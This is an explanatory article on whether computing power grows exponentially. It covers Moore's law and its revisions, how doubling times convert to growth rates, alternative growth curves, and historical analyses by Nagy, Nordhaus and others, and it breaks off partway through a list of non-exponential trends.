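# Is the growth of computing power exponential? The shape of hardware trends and what it means for AI forecasts

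## What is said to double, and how is it measured?

Computing power is the amount of calculation that one or more machines can do in a given time. Since the 1950s, it has grown by a fairly regular factor each year. Engineers and journalists commonly call this growth exponential, and many AI forecasts assume it will continue. The best-known description of it is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. In its usual form, the law is that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years. People also use the name for trends in the speed, price and other properties of computers, which have changed at different rates, but the law strictly covers only the number of components.

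A transistor is a switch in which a small electrical signal at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Computers represent ones and zeros by turning these switches on and off. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows from its inputs by a fixed rule, such as being on only if both inputs are on. Enough gates can add, multiply and store numbers. In the 1950s, manufacturers made transistors individually and wired them to the other components of a circuit (resistors, capacitors and diodes). An integrated circuit, or chip, has all these components and their wiring on one piece of silicon. Factories print the circuit pattern onto a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut the wafer into chips.

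### Moore's forecast of 1965

Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian manufacturer, when the trade magazine *Electronics* asked him for an article for its 35th anniversary. Chips were then expensive, and the military bought most of them. Moore later recalled that he wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to make electronics (Microprocessor Report, 2005). His article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), therefore examined how the cost per component changes as a manufacturer puts more components on a chip.

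As more components are put on a chip, the cost per component falls at first, because the silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or fifty. But defects are scattered randomly over a wafer, and a single one can ruin a chip. Chips with more components are more likely to fail, and the cost of the failed chips is spread over the working ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that any chip costs a dollar to make. With 10 components and no failures, each component costs 10 cents. With 50 components and four chips in five working, each costs 2.5 cents. With 100 components and only one chip in four working, the cost goes back up to 4 cents. The cost curve is U-shaped, and at any date some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component.

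Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when a component would cost a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. The number that doubled each year was therefore the one at the bottom of the U, which he called the "complexity for minimum component costs". A manufacturer could always build a bigger chip and pay more per component. Tom Halfhill, in a sceptical essay for Microprocessor Report (2004), complained that the popular version of the law omits this cost condition and counts only transistors, whereas Moore had also counted resistors and diodes. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law keeps part of the condition, defining the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

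Moore's forecast did not depend on smaller components. He estimated that existing methods could place a transistor every two-thousandths of an inch, which is 500 to the inch and 250,000 to the square inch. At that density, 65,000 components would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and the wafers of the day had room for that. The obstacle was the low share of chips that came out working, which he thought engineering effort alone could raise.

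### The five points and the logarithmic scale

Moore's graph had five unlabeled points. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes the Fairchild products behind them, which David Laws of the Computer History Museum worked out from an old memo and a photograph. The device for 1963 is Laws's best guess, and the last device may date from late 1964.

| Year | Device | Components | Logarithm to base 2 | Count if doubling yearly from 1 in 1959 |
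|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half-shift register | 18 | 4.2 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 5.9 | 64 |

Moore plotted the fourth column. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it, so the logarithm of 8 is 3 and that of 16 is 4. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,010 to 1,020. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. An ordinary axis tall enough for 65,000 components would have put all five of Moore's points at the very bottom.

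A straight line on such a chart means that the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, because equal vertical distances represent equal ratios. A quantity that starts at N₀ and doubles every T years has the value N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T) after t years. Taking logarithms gives log₂ N(t) = log₂ N₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T. Moore's points rise by 5.9 doublings in six years, so T is almost exactly one year. Many charts label the axis 1, 10, 100 and so on, so that each labelled step is about 3.3 doublings, but the shape of the line is the same. Where the line becomes less steep, the proportional growth rate is falling, even if the number of components added each year is still rising.

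The figure of 65,000 comes from extending the line to 1975, sixteen doublings after 1959, since 2^16 is 65,536. Halfhill objected that Moore's numbers are inconsistent, because 50 components in 1965 would double to 1,600 by 1970 and 51,200 by 1975. Moore's estimate of 1,000 for 1970 is indeed too low, since the line gives 2,048. On the chart, though, a factor of two is only one step in sixteen, so the error is easy to miss. Logarithmic charts make such errors look small, so the vertical scale is worth checking before judging the fit.

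Moore also chose which chips to plot. Mollick (2006), a management scholar then at MIT, noticed that Moore's updated graph of 1975 has no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore later explained that few products of those years came close to what the factories could make. Mollick concludes that the missing chips would have fallen below the line and that growth looked smoother than it was. EEJournal describes two Fairchild chips from those years that nearly matched yearly doubling. One from 1966 had 125 components and one from 1967 had about 264, where doubling gives 128 and 256. But a colleague of Moore's had chosen them in 1967 to illustrate the doubling for a talk, and the 264 is an estimate from a photograph. They suggest that the best chips kept pace, which is consistent with Mollick's point about ordinary ones, and the early trend describes only those best chips.

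### The revision of 1975, and where 18 months comes from

Ten years later, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had allowed about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together these account for a factor of 640, which left a factor of about 100 unexplained. Moore attributed this to "cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the chip on insulation, wiring and gaps.

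Cleverness of this kind stops helping once a chip has no wasted space left. The chip that Moore plotted for 1975 was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory whose cells sit directly beside one another, and he thought better packing could yield at most another factor of four. Of the 16 doublings between 1959 and 1975, about 4.3 came from larger chip area, 5 from finer lines and 6.7 from cleverness. Without cleverness, there would have been 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore's own, rougher estimate was that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

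Moore correctly predicted the new doubling rate, but the change came earlier than he expected. CCD memories failed as a product because stray radiation corrupted their contents, so the remaining gain from packing components more densely never came, and according to Mollick the rate changed almost at once. As a result, the chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had forecast in 1975.

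Neither of Moore's papers contains the figure of 18 months that popular accounts often attach to his law. "I never said 18 months," he told Scientific American in a 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*. In a later talk, reported by Kanellos (2003) in *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*, he attributed the figure to David House, an Intel executive, whose claim was about performance. Arnold, Kelly and King (2023), in *Gordon Moore, cofounder of chip titan Intel*, explain that chips gained performance from having both more transistors and better ones. Doubling every 18 months multiplies performance by about 2.5 over two years. If performance is proportional to the number of transistors times their speed, the number contributes a factor of 2 and the speed a factor of about 1.26. Kanellos put the actual doubling time for performance at around 20 months as of 2003, when the rise in clock speeds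 that had supplied much of the extra gain was coming to an end.

Halfhill instead attributes the 18-month figure to people who split the difference between 12 and 24 months because the compromise suited their data. He names none of them, and Moore's own testimony makes House the more likely source. But Halfhill's essay does show how much the doubling period affects the projected transistor count. Starting from 50 transistors in 1965, doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion in 2004, doubling every 18 months gives 3.3 billion, and doubling every 24 months gives 37 million. Intel's newest Itanium 2 that year, a large and expensive processor, had 592 million.

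### Measures that people run together

The component count depends on the chip's area, but logic density does not, because it is the number of logic transistors, the ones that calculate, per unit of area. If a manufacturer doubles a chip's area and changes nothing else, the transistor count doubles and the density stays the same. In Moore's 1975 breakdown, the component count had grown 65,000-fold, but chip area had grown 20-fold, so overall component density had grown only about 3,200-fold. The count was therefore doubling every 12 months and the density about every 16 or 17. The count also depends on the kind of transistor, because memory cells are regular and pack tightly. Halfhill noted that Intel could raise the Itanium 2's total by adding nine megabytes of on-chip memory, which does no arithmetic.

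Cost per transistor is the cost of a working chip divided by the number of transistors on it. Higher density lowers this cost only if the price of a processed wafer does not rise as fast. Cost per transistor is the measure closest to Moore's original concern.

Researchers in scientific computing and AI usually measure the speed of a single chip in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point number is stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and an operation is typically an addition or multiplication of two such numbers. FLOP without the "per second" counts operations, so a chip that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10^15 FLOP. Older sources often give speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Speed can rise without adding transistors. Intel's 486 processor ran at 20 MIPS in 1989 and an improved version reached 41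 MIPS in 1991, and Mollick reports the same transistor count for both.

Price-performance is speed per dollar, adjusted for inflation. It is what buyers care about, but it is also the measure most affected by market conditions. In the 1997 interview, Moore mentioned that memory chip prices had fallen 80 percent in a year. Because a glut caused the drop, most of that year's fivefold improvement in memory per dollar had little to do with technology.

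Operations per unit of energy (FLOP per joule, or equivalently FLOP/s per watt) determine how much computing a given supply of electricity will support. This measure also improves at its own rate. At a 2015 event for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, which Fortune (2015) covered, Intel's then chief executive Brian Krzanich said that the performance of the company's chips had improved 3,500-fold and their energy efficiency 90,000-fold. These are a company's rough figures for its own products, given at a celebration, but they differ by a factor of 26, which is too much for performance and efficiency to have improved at the same rate.

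Total installed computing power is the combined speed of every chip in service, whether in one machine, one company or the world. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), for example, charts the largest supercomputer of each year in FLOP/s. That figure can rise because the chips are faster or because the machine has more of them. Suppose chip speed doubles every two years, the number of chips in use doubles every year, and old chips are replaced with the latest ones. After two years there are four times as many chips, each twice as fast, so the total has grown eightfold. This means total computing power doubles every eight months, even though chip speed takes two years to double.

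## Are a doubling time, a compound rate and an exponential the same thing?

If chip speed doubles every two years, its compound growth rate is about 41 percent a year. The growth is exponential only if that rate stays constant. Otherwise both figures can mislead, because a quantity can double once per product generation and stay flat in between, and a compound rate can be the average of very different years.

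### Converting one figure into another

A quantity that grows at a compound annual rate r has the value N(t) = N₀ × (1 + r)^t after t years, with r written as a fraction, so that 41 percent is 0.41. The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + r)^T = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides (logarithms to the base e, about 2.718, written ln) gives T × ln(1 + r) = ln 2, and therefore:

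T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

A doubling time of T years corresponds to a compound annual rate of r = 2^(1/T) − 1. Scientists often write the same curve as N(t) = N₀ × e^(kt), where k = ln(1 + r) is the continuous rate, or the speed of growth at any instant divided by the size at that instant. k is smaller than r because growth early in the year itself grows during the rest of the year. The doubling time is ln 2/k, or about 0.693/k.

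For a doubling time of two years, the yearly factor is 2^(1/2) = 1.414, so r is 41 percent and k is 0.347. For 18 months, the factor is 2^(1/1.5) = 1.587, so r is 59 percent and k is 0.462. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) puts the growth in AI chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023. That makes k equal to ln 1.49 = 0.399 and the doubling time 0.693/0.399 = 1.74 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 1.7. Epoch AI also expresses the trend as 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and 0.17 is the base-10 logarithm of 1.49.

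The table also includes two faster trends from the same source. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and the training compute of leading language models (the total number of operations used to train each one) grows fivefold a year.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Compound annual rate | Continuous rate k | OOM per year | Factor over ten years |
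|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.41 | 41% | 0.347 | 0.15 | 32 |
| 1.74 years | 1.49 | 49% | 0.399 | 0.17 | 54 |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 59% | 0.462 | 0.20 | 102 |
| 9 months | 2.52 | 152% | 0.924 | 0.40 | 10,300 |
| 5.2 months | 5.00 | 400% | 1.609 | 0.70 | 9.8 million |

Common mistakes in converting between these figures can cause large errors over ten years. Doubling every two years means growing about 41 percent a year, not 50 percent, which would give 2.25-fold growth in two years. The continuous rate for the same doubling time is 0.35 a year, and mistaking it for a compound rate of 35 percent gives 20-fold growth over ten years instead of 32-fold. Bankers estimate doubling times by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, which works well at 5 percent. At 49 percent, this method gives a doubling time of 1.43 years, which implies 128-fold growth over ten years instead of the correct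 54-fold.

Even correct rounding changes the result, since a doubling time of exactly 1.7 years would give 59-fold growth over ten years. Measurement uncertainty matters much more. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent a year for its estimate, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Over ten years, those two rates give 22-fold and 159-fold growth.

### Doubling once per generation

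Manufacturers release chips in generations, so the speed of the best chip on the market rises in steps. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and is twice as fast as the last. After t years, the best chip's speed is N₀ × 2^⌊t/2⌋, where N₀ is the starting speed and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The smooth curve N₀ × 2^(t/2) matches this speed on each release day, then rises above it until it is almost twice as high just before the next release.

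The growth rate measured on a staircase depends on the start and end dates. From a month before the year 2 release to a month after the year 4 release, speed quadruples in 26 months, an apparent doubling time of 13 months. From a month after the year 2 release to a month before the year 4 release, speed does not grow at all. The error shrinks over longer periods. Over 20 years, counting one step too many or too few gives eleven or nine doublings instead of ten, so the estimated doubling time is 1.8 or 2.2 years instead of 2.

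There is some evidence that steps describe single technologies better than smooth curves do. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and checked the results against held-back data. In one of them, Sood and colleagues (2012) proposed a "step and wait" model. They tested it on 25 technologies from six markets, including computer memory, data transfer and display monitors, and held back the last five years of each record. Their model had smaller errors than an exponential, several S-curves and the other methods they tried. But they were testing their own model, and five years is a short time in which to judge the long-run shape of a curve.

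To convert a doubling per generation into an annual rate, a forecaster also needs to know how long a generation lasts. If the interval slips from two years to three, each generation can still be twice as fast as the last, but the compound rate falls from 41 to 26 percent a year. Over 20 years, a two-year interval allows ten new generations and 1,024-fold growth, while a three-year interval allows six and 64-fold growth. The rate also falls to 26 percent if generations still arrive every two years but each is only 1.59 times as fast as the last.

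### Average rates and constant rates

The average compound rate over several years is the geometric mean of the yearly growth factors, minus 1. For n years, that mean is the nth root of the factors multiplied together. An ordinary average of the percentages gives the wrong answer. A quantity that doubles in one year and stays flat in the next has grown by 41 percent a year, but the ordinary average of 100 and 0 percent is 50 percent.

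The average compound rate is a geometric mean, so it depends only on the first value, the last value and the number of years between them. Suppose three lines of chips each become 32 times faster over a decade. One gets 41 percent faster every year, another doubles in speed every year for five years and then stops improving, and the third stays flat for five years and then doubles every year for five. All three have an average compound rate of 41 percent a year, but extending their latest growth into the eleventh year would give gains of 41 percent, zero and 100 percent respectively.

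Fitting a straight line through all the points on a logarithmic chart also uses the years in between, but it still gives a single rate whether or not growth was steady. The 49 percent for AI chips comes from such a fit, although Epoch AI found that price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Using only the first and last quarters, from early 2023 to late 2025, gives about 40 percent a year. The two methods would have agreed if growth had been steady.

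A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over any two periods of equal length, so N(t + s)/N(t) = e^(ks) for every starting date t. A forecaster can check whether past growth was exponential by dividing the record into shorter periods and comparing their growth rates. To project that growth into the future, the forecaster also needs a reason to think that whatever kept the rate constant will persist.

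### Curves whose growth rate changes

The alternatives to an exponential differ in how the growth rate changes. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper on human population, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot derived three of the main curves from one equation. The increase per year is a × N, where N is the number of people and a is the growth per person, births minus deaths. If a is constant, the population grows exponentially, and a is the continuous rate.

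In a crowded environment, a falls as N rises, because individuals compete for food and space. The simplest assumption is a straight-line fall, a = a₀ − a₁N. Growth then stops when N reaches a₀/a₁, which is the ceiling L. The result is the logistic curve:

N(t) = L / (1 + A × e^(−bt))

Here b is the continuous growth rate when N is tiny, and A sets the starting point. While N is far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential. It grows fastest in absolute terms at half the ceiling, then flattens. Von Foerster and colleagues noted that this curve had described fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

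Tsai and colleagues found that another S-curve, the Gompertz curve, is also in frequent use. Its formula is N(t) = L × e^(−A × e^(−bt)), and its growth rate falls by a fixed percentage each year. Its absolute growth peaks earlier than the logistic's, at about 37 percent of the ceiling, and it approaches the ceiling more slowly. Knowing the ceiling is therefore not enough to predict when growth will slow down.

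Von Foerster and his co-authors thought that people differed from fruit flies because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural hazards. They let a rise with N, as a = a₀ × N^(1/h). The solution is hyperbolic growth:

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^h

As t approaches t₀, the denominator shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The time to the next doubling is (1 − 2^(−1/h)) × (t₀ − t), a fixed share of the time left. When h is 1, that share is one half, so with 64 years left, the next doubling takes 32 years, the one after it 16, then 8, 4 and so on. These times add up to 64 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before t₀.

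The engineers fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. They obtained h = 0.99 and a singularity on 13 November 2026, give or take about five and a half years. The curve typically missed the data by 7 percent. The engineers calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence of his time. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula outperformed many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but that population growth fell behind it from about 1993, partly because birth rates declined. No population can be infinite, so growth had to fall behind the curve before the singularity, but the close fit to past data didn't show when.

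Growth can also speed up indefinitely without a singularity. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed for computing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, write it as:

ln N(t) = ζ + e^(η + θt)

The continuous rate is θ × e^(η + θt), which rises by the same percentage each year when θ is positive. The implied doubling time falls by a fixed percentage each year but never reaches zero, so N stays finite at every date, though it soon becomes very large.

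Subexponential growth slows down without necessarily having a ceiling. The standard example is power-law growth, N(t) = N₀ × (1 + t/c)^p, where c is a number of years and p is a positive exponent. Its continuous rate is p/(c + t), which falls towards zero, and its doubling time is (2^(1/p) − 1) × (c + t), which lengthens by the same amount every year. N can still double any number of times, so it has no ceiling.

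A single formula from Nagy and colleagues covers power-law, exponential and hyperbolic growth:

N(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

The constants α and β set the starting level and the rate, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes e^(α + βt), an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives a power law, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola with a singularity at t = −(α + 1/λ)/β. The doubling time at any moment is ln 2 divided by the current continuous rate, and it changes by λ × ln 2 years per year. It shortens by about 13 days each year if λ = −0.05 and lengthens by the same amount if λ = +0.05. In the first case, a doubling time that is two years now would reach zero in about 58 years.

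A piecewise exponential, finally, has a constant rate that changes abruptly at some date τ:

ln N(t) = α + βt until τ, and α + βt + γ(t − τ) afterwards

On a logarithmic chart, this is two straight lines that meet at τ. The continuous rate is β before the break and β + γ after it, so growth slows if γ is negative. If the interval between chip generations lengthened from two years to three, the trend would have this shape, apart from the steps at each new generation. The form is easy to fit because a break can go wherever the data bend, but this flexibility weakens its forecasts. As Nagy and colleagues point out, someone who allows two trends has no grounds for ruling out a third. The formula gives no way to predict when the next break will come.

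### The same start, carried forward to 2046

Hypothetical curves that start alike show the practical difference between these forms. Each curve equals 1 in 2026 and 2 in 2028, so its first doubling takes two years. The exponential keeps doubling every two years, reaching 2^5 = 32 by 2036 and 2^10 = 1,024 by 2046.

If each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last (2 years, then 2.4, then 2.88), the first n doublings take 2 × (1.2^n − 1)/0.2 years, or 10 × (1.2^n − 1). Setting this equal to 10 years gives 1.2^n = 2, so n = ln 2/ln 1.2 = 3.80 doublings, and the value in 2036 is 2^3.80 = 14. Setting it equal to 20 years gives 1.2^n = 3, so n = 6.03 and the value in 2046 is 65. Eliminating n gives the value after t years, N(t) = (1 + t/10)^3.80, which is a power law.

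If each doubling instead takes 10 percent less time than the last, the first n doublings take 2 × (1 − 0.9^n)/0.1 years, or 20 × (1 − 0.9^n). At 10 years, 0.9^n = 0.5, so n = 6.58 and the value is 96. The total time stays below 20 years however large n becomes, so the curve goes to infinity (a singularity) in 2046. This is hyperbolic growth, given by N(t) = 1/(1 − t/20)^6.58.

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 has the form 100/(1 + A × e^(−bt)), where t is the number of years since 2026. A starting value of 1 gives A = 99. If the value reaches 2 after two years, then 1 + 99 × e^(−2b) = 50, so e^(2b) = 99/49, or about 2.02. By 2036, five two-year periods have passed, so e^(bt) is (99/49)^5, or about 33.7, and the value is 100/(1 + 99/33.7), or about 25. By 2046, e^(bt) is (99/49)^10, or about 1,133, and the value is 100/(1 + 99/1,133), or about 92.

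The table adds three more curves with the same first two years. The double exponential has a continuous growth rate that rises 5 percent a year. The Gompertz curve has the same ceiling as the logistic, and the piecewise exponential switches in 2031 from doubling every two years to doubling every three years.

| Curve | 2031 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
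| Piecewise exponential, three years from 2031 | 5.7 | 18 | 181 |
| Power law, each doubling 20% longer | 4.7 | 14 | 65 |
| Gompertz, ceiling of 100 | 4.7 | 13 | 41 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 5.5 | 25 | 92 |
| Double exponential, rate rising 5% a year | 6.5 | 70 | 72,000 |
| Hyperbolic, each doubling 10% shorter | 6.6 | 96 | infinite |

After five years, the highest value is only 1.4 times the lowest. A staircase can differ from its own smooth curve by more than that, up to a factor of two, so an observer following successive chip generations could easily miss the difference between the curves. After ten years the highest value is seven times the lowest, and after twenty the curves are very far apart.

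The logistic curve is particularly hard to recognise early. In 2031 it is 2 percent below the exponential, and on an ordinary axis it keeps getting steeper until 2039. Its ceiling is just as hard to estimate. A logistic curve with the same first two years but a ceiling of 1,000 instead of 100 would reach 5.6 instead of 5.5 in 2031, and 509 instead of 92 in 2046. To detect this tenfold difference in the ceiling from five years of data, the measurements would have to be accurate to within about 2 percent.

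For a short forecast, measuring the current rate matters more than choosing the right curve. An exponential that doubles every 18 months reaches 10 in 2031, while one that doubles every two years reaches 5.7, and every other curve in the table is closer to 5.7. Over twenty years, the choice of curve can matter far more. Shortening the doubling time to 18 months multiplies the 2046 value by ten, while the logistic divides it by eleven and the hyperbola makes it infinite. Nagy and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted four of these forms to long series on information technology. The curves lay close together over the data but diverged widely beyond it, which limits how well statistical tests on past data can identify the right curve.

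## Which curve fits the long record?

A single exponential is a poor fit to the longest records of computing performance, which begin with nineteenth-century mechanical calculators. Growth was slow before the Second World War and much faster afterwards. Researchers have described the change as steady acceleration, as a break between two exponentials and as a series of S-curves. The evidence against a constant growth rate is stronger than the evidence for any one of these alternatives.

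### Six series of record performance

In 2006, Koh and Magee published data on three functions of information technology: storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. They compiled six series, measuring storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, plus a cost version of each. Each series spans several technologies. The calculation series, for example, begin with mechanical calculators and continue through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic scale and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential.

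Nagy and colleagues reanalysed these data in the 2011 paper whose formulas appeared above. Like Koh and Magee, they kept only the records, meaning devices that outperformed everything before them, so a researcher has to find only the best device of each period. An ordinary straight-line fit assumes that the trend is straight and that the errors are independent, so that a point above the line doesn't help predict where the next one will fall. They noticed that neither assumption held for the six series.

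To relax the first assumption, they used the formula with the shape parameter λ, from a method by the statisticians Box and Cox. The parameter is zero for an exponential, positive for a power law and negative for a hyperbola, so estimating it from the data tests the exponential against both slower and faster curves.

To relax the second assumption, they let the correlation between two errors decay as e^(−d/ρ), where d is the number of years between them and ρ is a constant estimated from the data. Errors ρ years apart have a correlation of 0.37, and errors 3ρ years apart a correlation of 0.05. Without this correlation in the model, ten neighbouring points above a line would count as ten separate pieces of evidence for a bend, even if they all came from one lucky period.

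λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so doubling times had been shrinking. A negative λ also implies a singularity at a finite date, but Nagy and colleagues found the six dates too uncertain to be meaningful.

They also fitted a double exponential and a two-piece exponential. For the latter, they let the computer choose the date of the break. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that people can tell "any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They compared the curves by the Bayesian information criterion:

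BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of constants in the model and L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the fitted model. A lower score is better. The first term penalises flexible curves, which can fit almost anything. With 30 data points, for example, a model with two extra constants must make the data 30 times as probable to match the simpler model's score.

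The two-piece exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse in four. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences much too small to rank these three curves. They could reject only the single exponential, which scored worse than both the hyperbola and the two-piece exponential in every series. The six results are not independent, though, because performance and performance per dollar depend on many of the same advances.

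Nagy and colleagues suggest a possible reason for such curves in the paper's appendix. Suppose an innovation needs many separate advances and becomes possible only when the last is complete. Its date is then the latest of many random dates, and in most cases such a maximum follows one of three known probability distributions. They also assume that the costs of independent technologies add up. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add up, which leads to a cost of −ln F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the innovation has arrived by time t. Under that assumption, one of the distributions produces power-law growth, one exponential and one hyperbolic. The theory therefore allows all three shapes and gives no reason to expect a negative λ in advance.

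Nagy and colleagues warn that their curves describe the past and may predict badly, because they fitted and compared them on the same data. Two years later, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) measured how errors grow with the length of a forecast. Using records is also a problem because historians know of few early machines and many recent ones, and the best of many is likely to be closer to the true frontier than the best of a few. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from this improvement in coverage. The error model could also matter, since it assumes that every deviation from the trend eventually fades. If a lucky decade instead raised performance permanently, growth with a constant average rate could produce a curve that looks bent.

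The series end in the early 2000s, so later data provide an independent check. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. If the trend were a hyperbola or a double exponential, the decline would have sped up.

### A break around 1945

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled a different record, covering 253 devices from calculation by hand to the computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew about two trillion-fold, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell about seven trillion-fold.

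Nordhaus searched for the year in which a single change of trend would fit best and found 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. He also estimated a separate rate of cost decline for each decade from 1945. His rates are continuous, and the other columns of the table show them converted into growth in price-performance.

| Period | Continuous rate per year | Compound annual rate | Doubling time |
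|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 0.9 years |
| After 1995 | 60.8% | 84% | 1.1 years |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nordhaus also estimated early progress by comparing typical devices from successive periods, and got around 3 percent a year, close to the average for the whole economy. By either method, progress was much faster in the following decades.

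Kurzweil's double exponential does not match this pattern well. He considered equations in which computing power becomes infinite at a finite date, but chose a curve whose growth rate rises exponentially forever. On that curve, growth should be faster in each decade than in the one before. In Nordhaus's table, growth slowed in each decade from 1945 to 1985, then jumped, then slowed a little. A hyperbola has the same problem, since its growth rate also only rises. Both curves can still fit a long series reasonably well if the statistical model treats a slow decade as a run of correlated errors.

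Of the changes in the table, only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are highly significant, and Nordhaus could not determine exactly when or why growth slowed between them. He also gives a simpler summary, in which costs fell at a continuous rate of 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after 1980. Those rates correspond to doubling times of 1.9 and 1.1 years.

The early data are poor. Nordhaus and an assistant found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three. Even the abacus is hard to rate, because its speed depends on the user's skill. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Nordhaus concluded that a champion could calculate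 about 4.5 times as fast as a person working by hand, but that someone with the lowest abacus licence was only about 10 percent faster. Errors of this size are too small to cast doubt on the break in the 1940s, because a threefold error spread over a century changes the growth rate by only about 1 percentage point a year.

Nordhaus also had to change his measure of performance. He used addition speed for the earliest machines, formulas that combine memory and speed for mid-century ones, and standard sets of test programs for modern ones. To check whether errors had accumulated, a colleague had a personal computer carry out 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times by the chained index, a difference of 15 percent, which is negligible over such a range. Growth over a single decade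 is more sensitive to the choice of test. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew at a continuous rate of 62 percent a year in Nordhaus's index and 52 percent on a commercial test for personal computers.

Nordhaus also disagrees with Nagy and colleagues about what a break means. He regards the 1940s as a major discontinuity, and his list of technologies dates relay computers to 1939 and vacuum-tube computers to 1942. Nagy and colleagues decline to interpret their fitted break dates as technological revolutions. A century of smooth acceleration would give forecasters some reason to expect further acceleration, but a single switch from mechanical to electronic calculation would not, because it can happen only once.

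### What people mean by exponential

Part of the disagreement is about words. In 2002 and 2003, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticised claims that computing had grown exponentially. Kurzweil replied that, if Tuomi were right, two computers Kurzweil had used could never have existed. They were a quarter-MIPS machine at MIT in 1967 that cost several million dollars and a 1,000-MIPS computer he had recently bought for $2,000. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that growth was linear.

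Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) that Tuomi never called growth linear and that his argument did not imply linear growth. They read Tuomi as using "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil as using it very loosely.

Kurzweil's second computer was 4,000 times as fast as his first and, if "several million" means three million, cost 1/1,500 as much. Price-performance therefore improved six million-fold in about 36 years, doubling every 1.6 years on average. But Nordhaus's figures for the same years include doubling times from 0.9 to 3.2 years. Extending the 1975–1985 trend for another decade would have predicted a ninefold gain, whereas the gain was about 1,700-fold at the rate Nordhaus estimates for 1985–1995. Kurzweil was right that the improvement had been enormous, but a forecaster who needs a constant rate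 has to use Tuomi's stricter meaning.

Muehlhauser had often met readers of popular books who believed that all information technologies grow roughly exponentially all the time. He and Rieber collected several that did not:

- Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, grew exponentially until 2004 and then stopped. The number of transistors per chip kept growing because manufacturers began to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.
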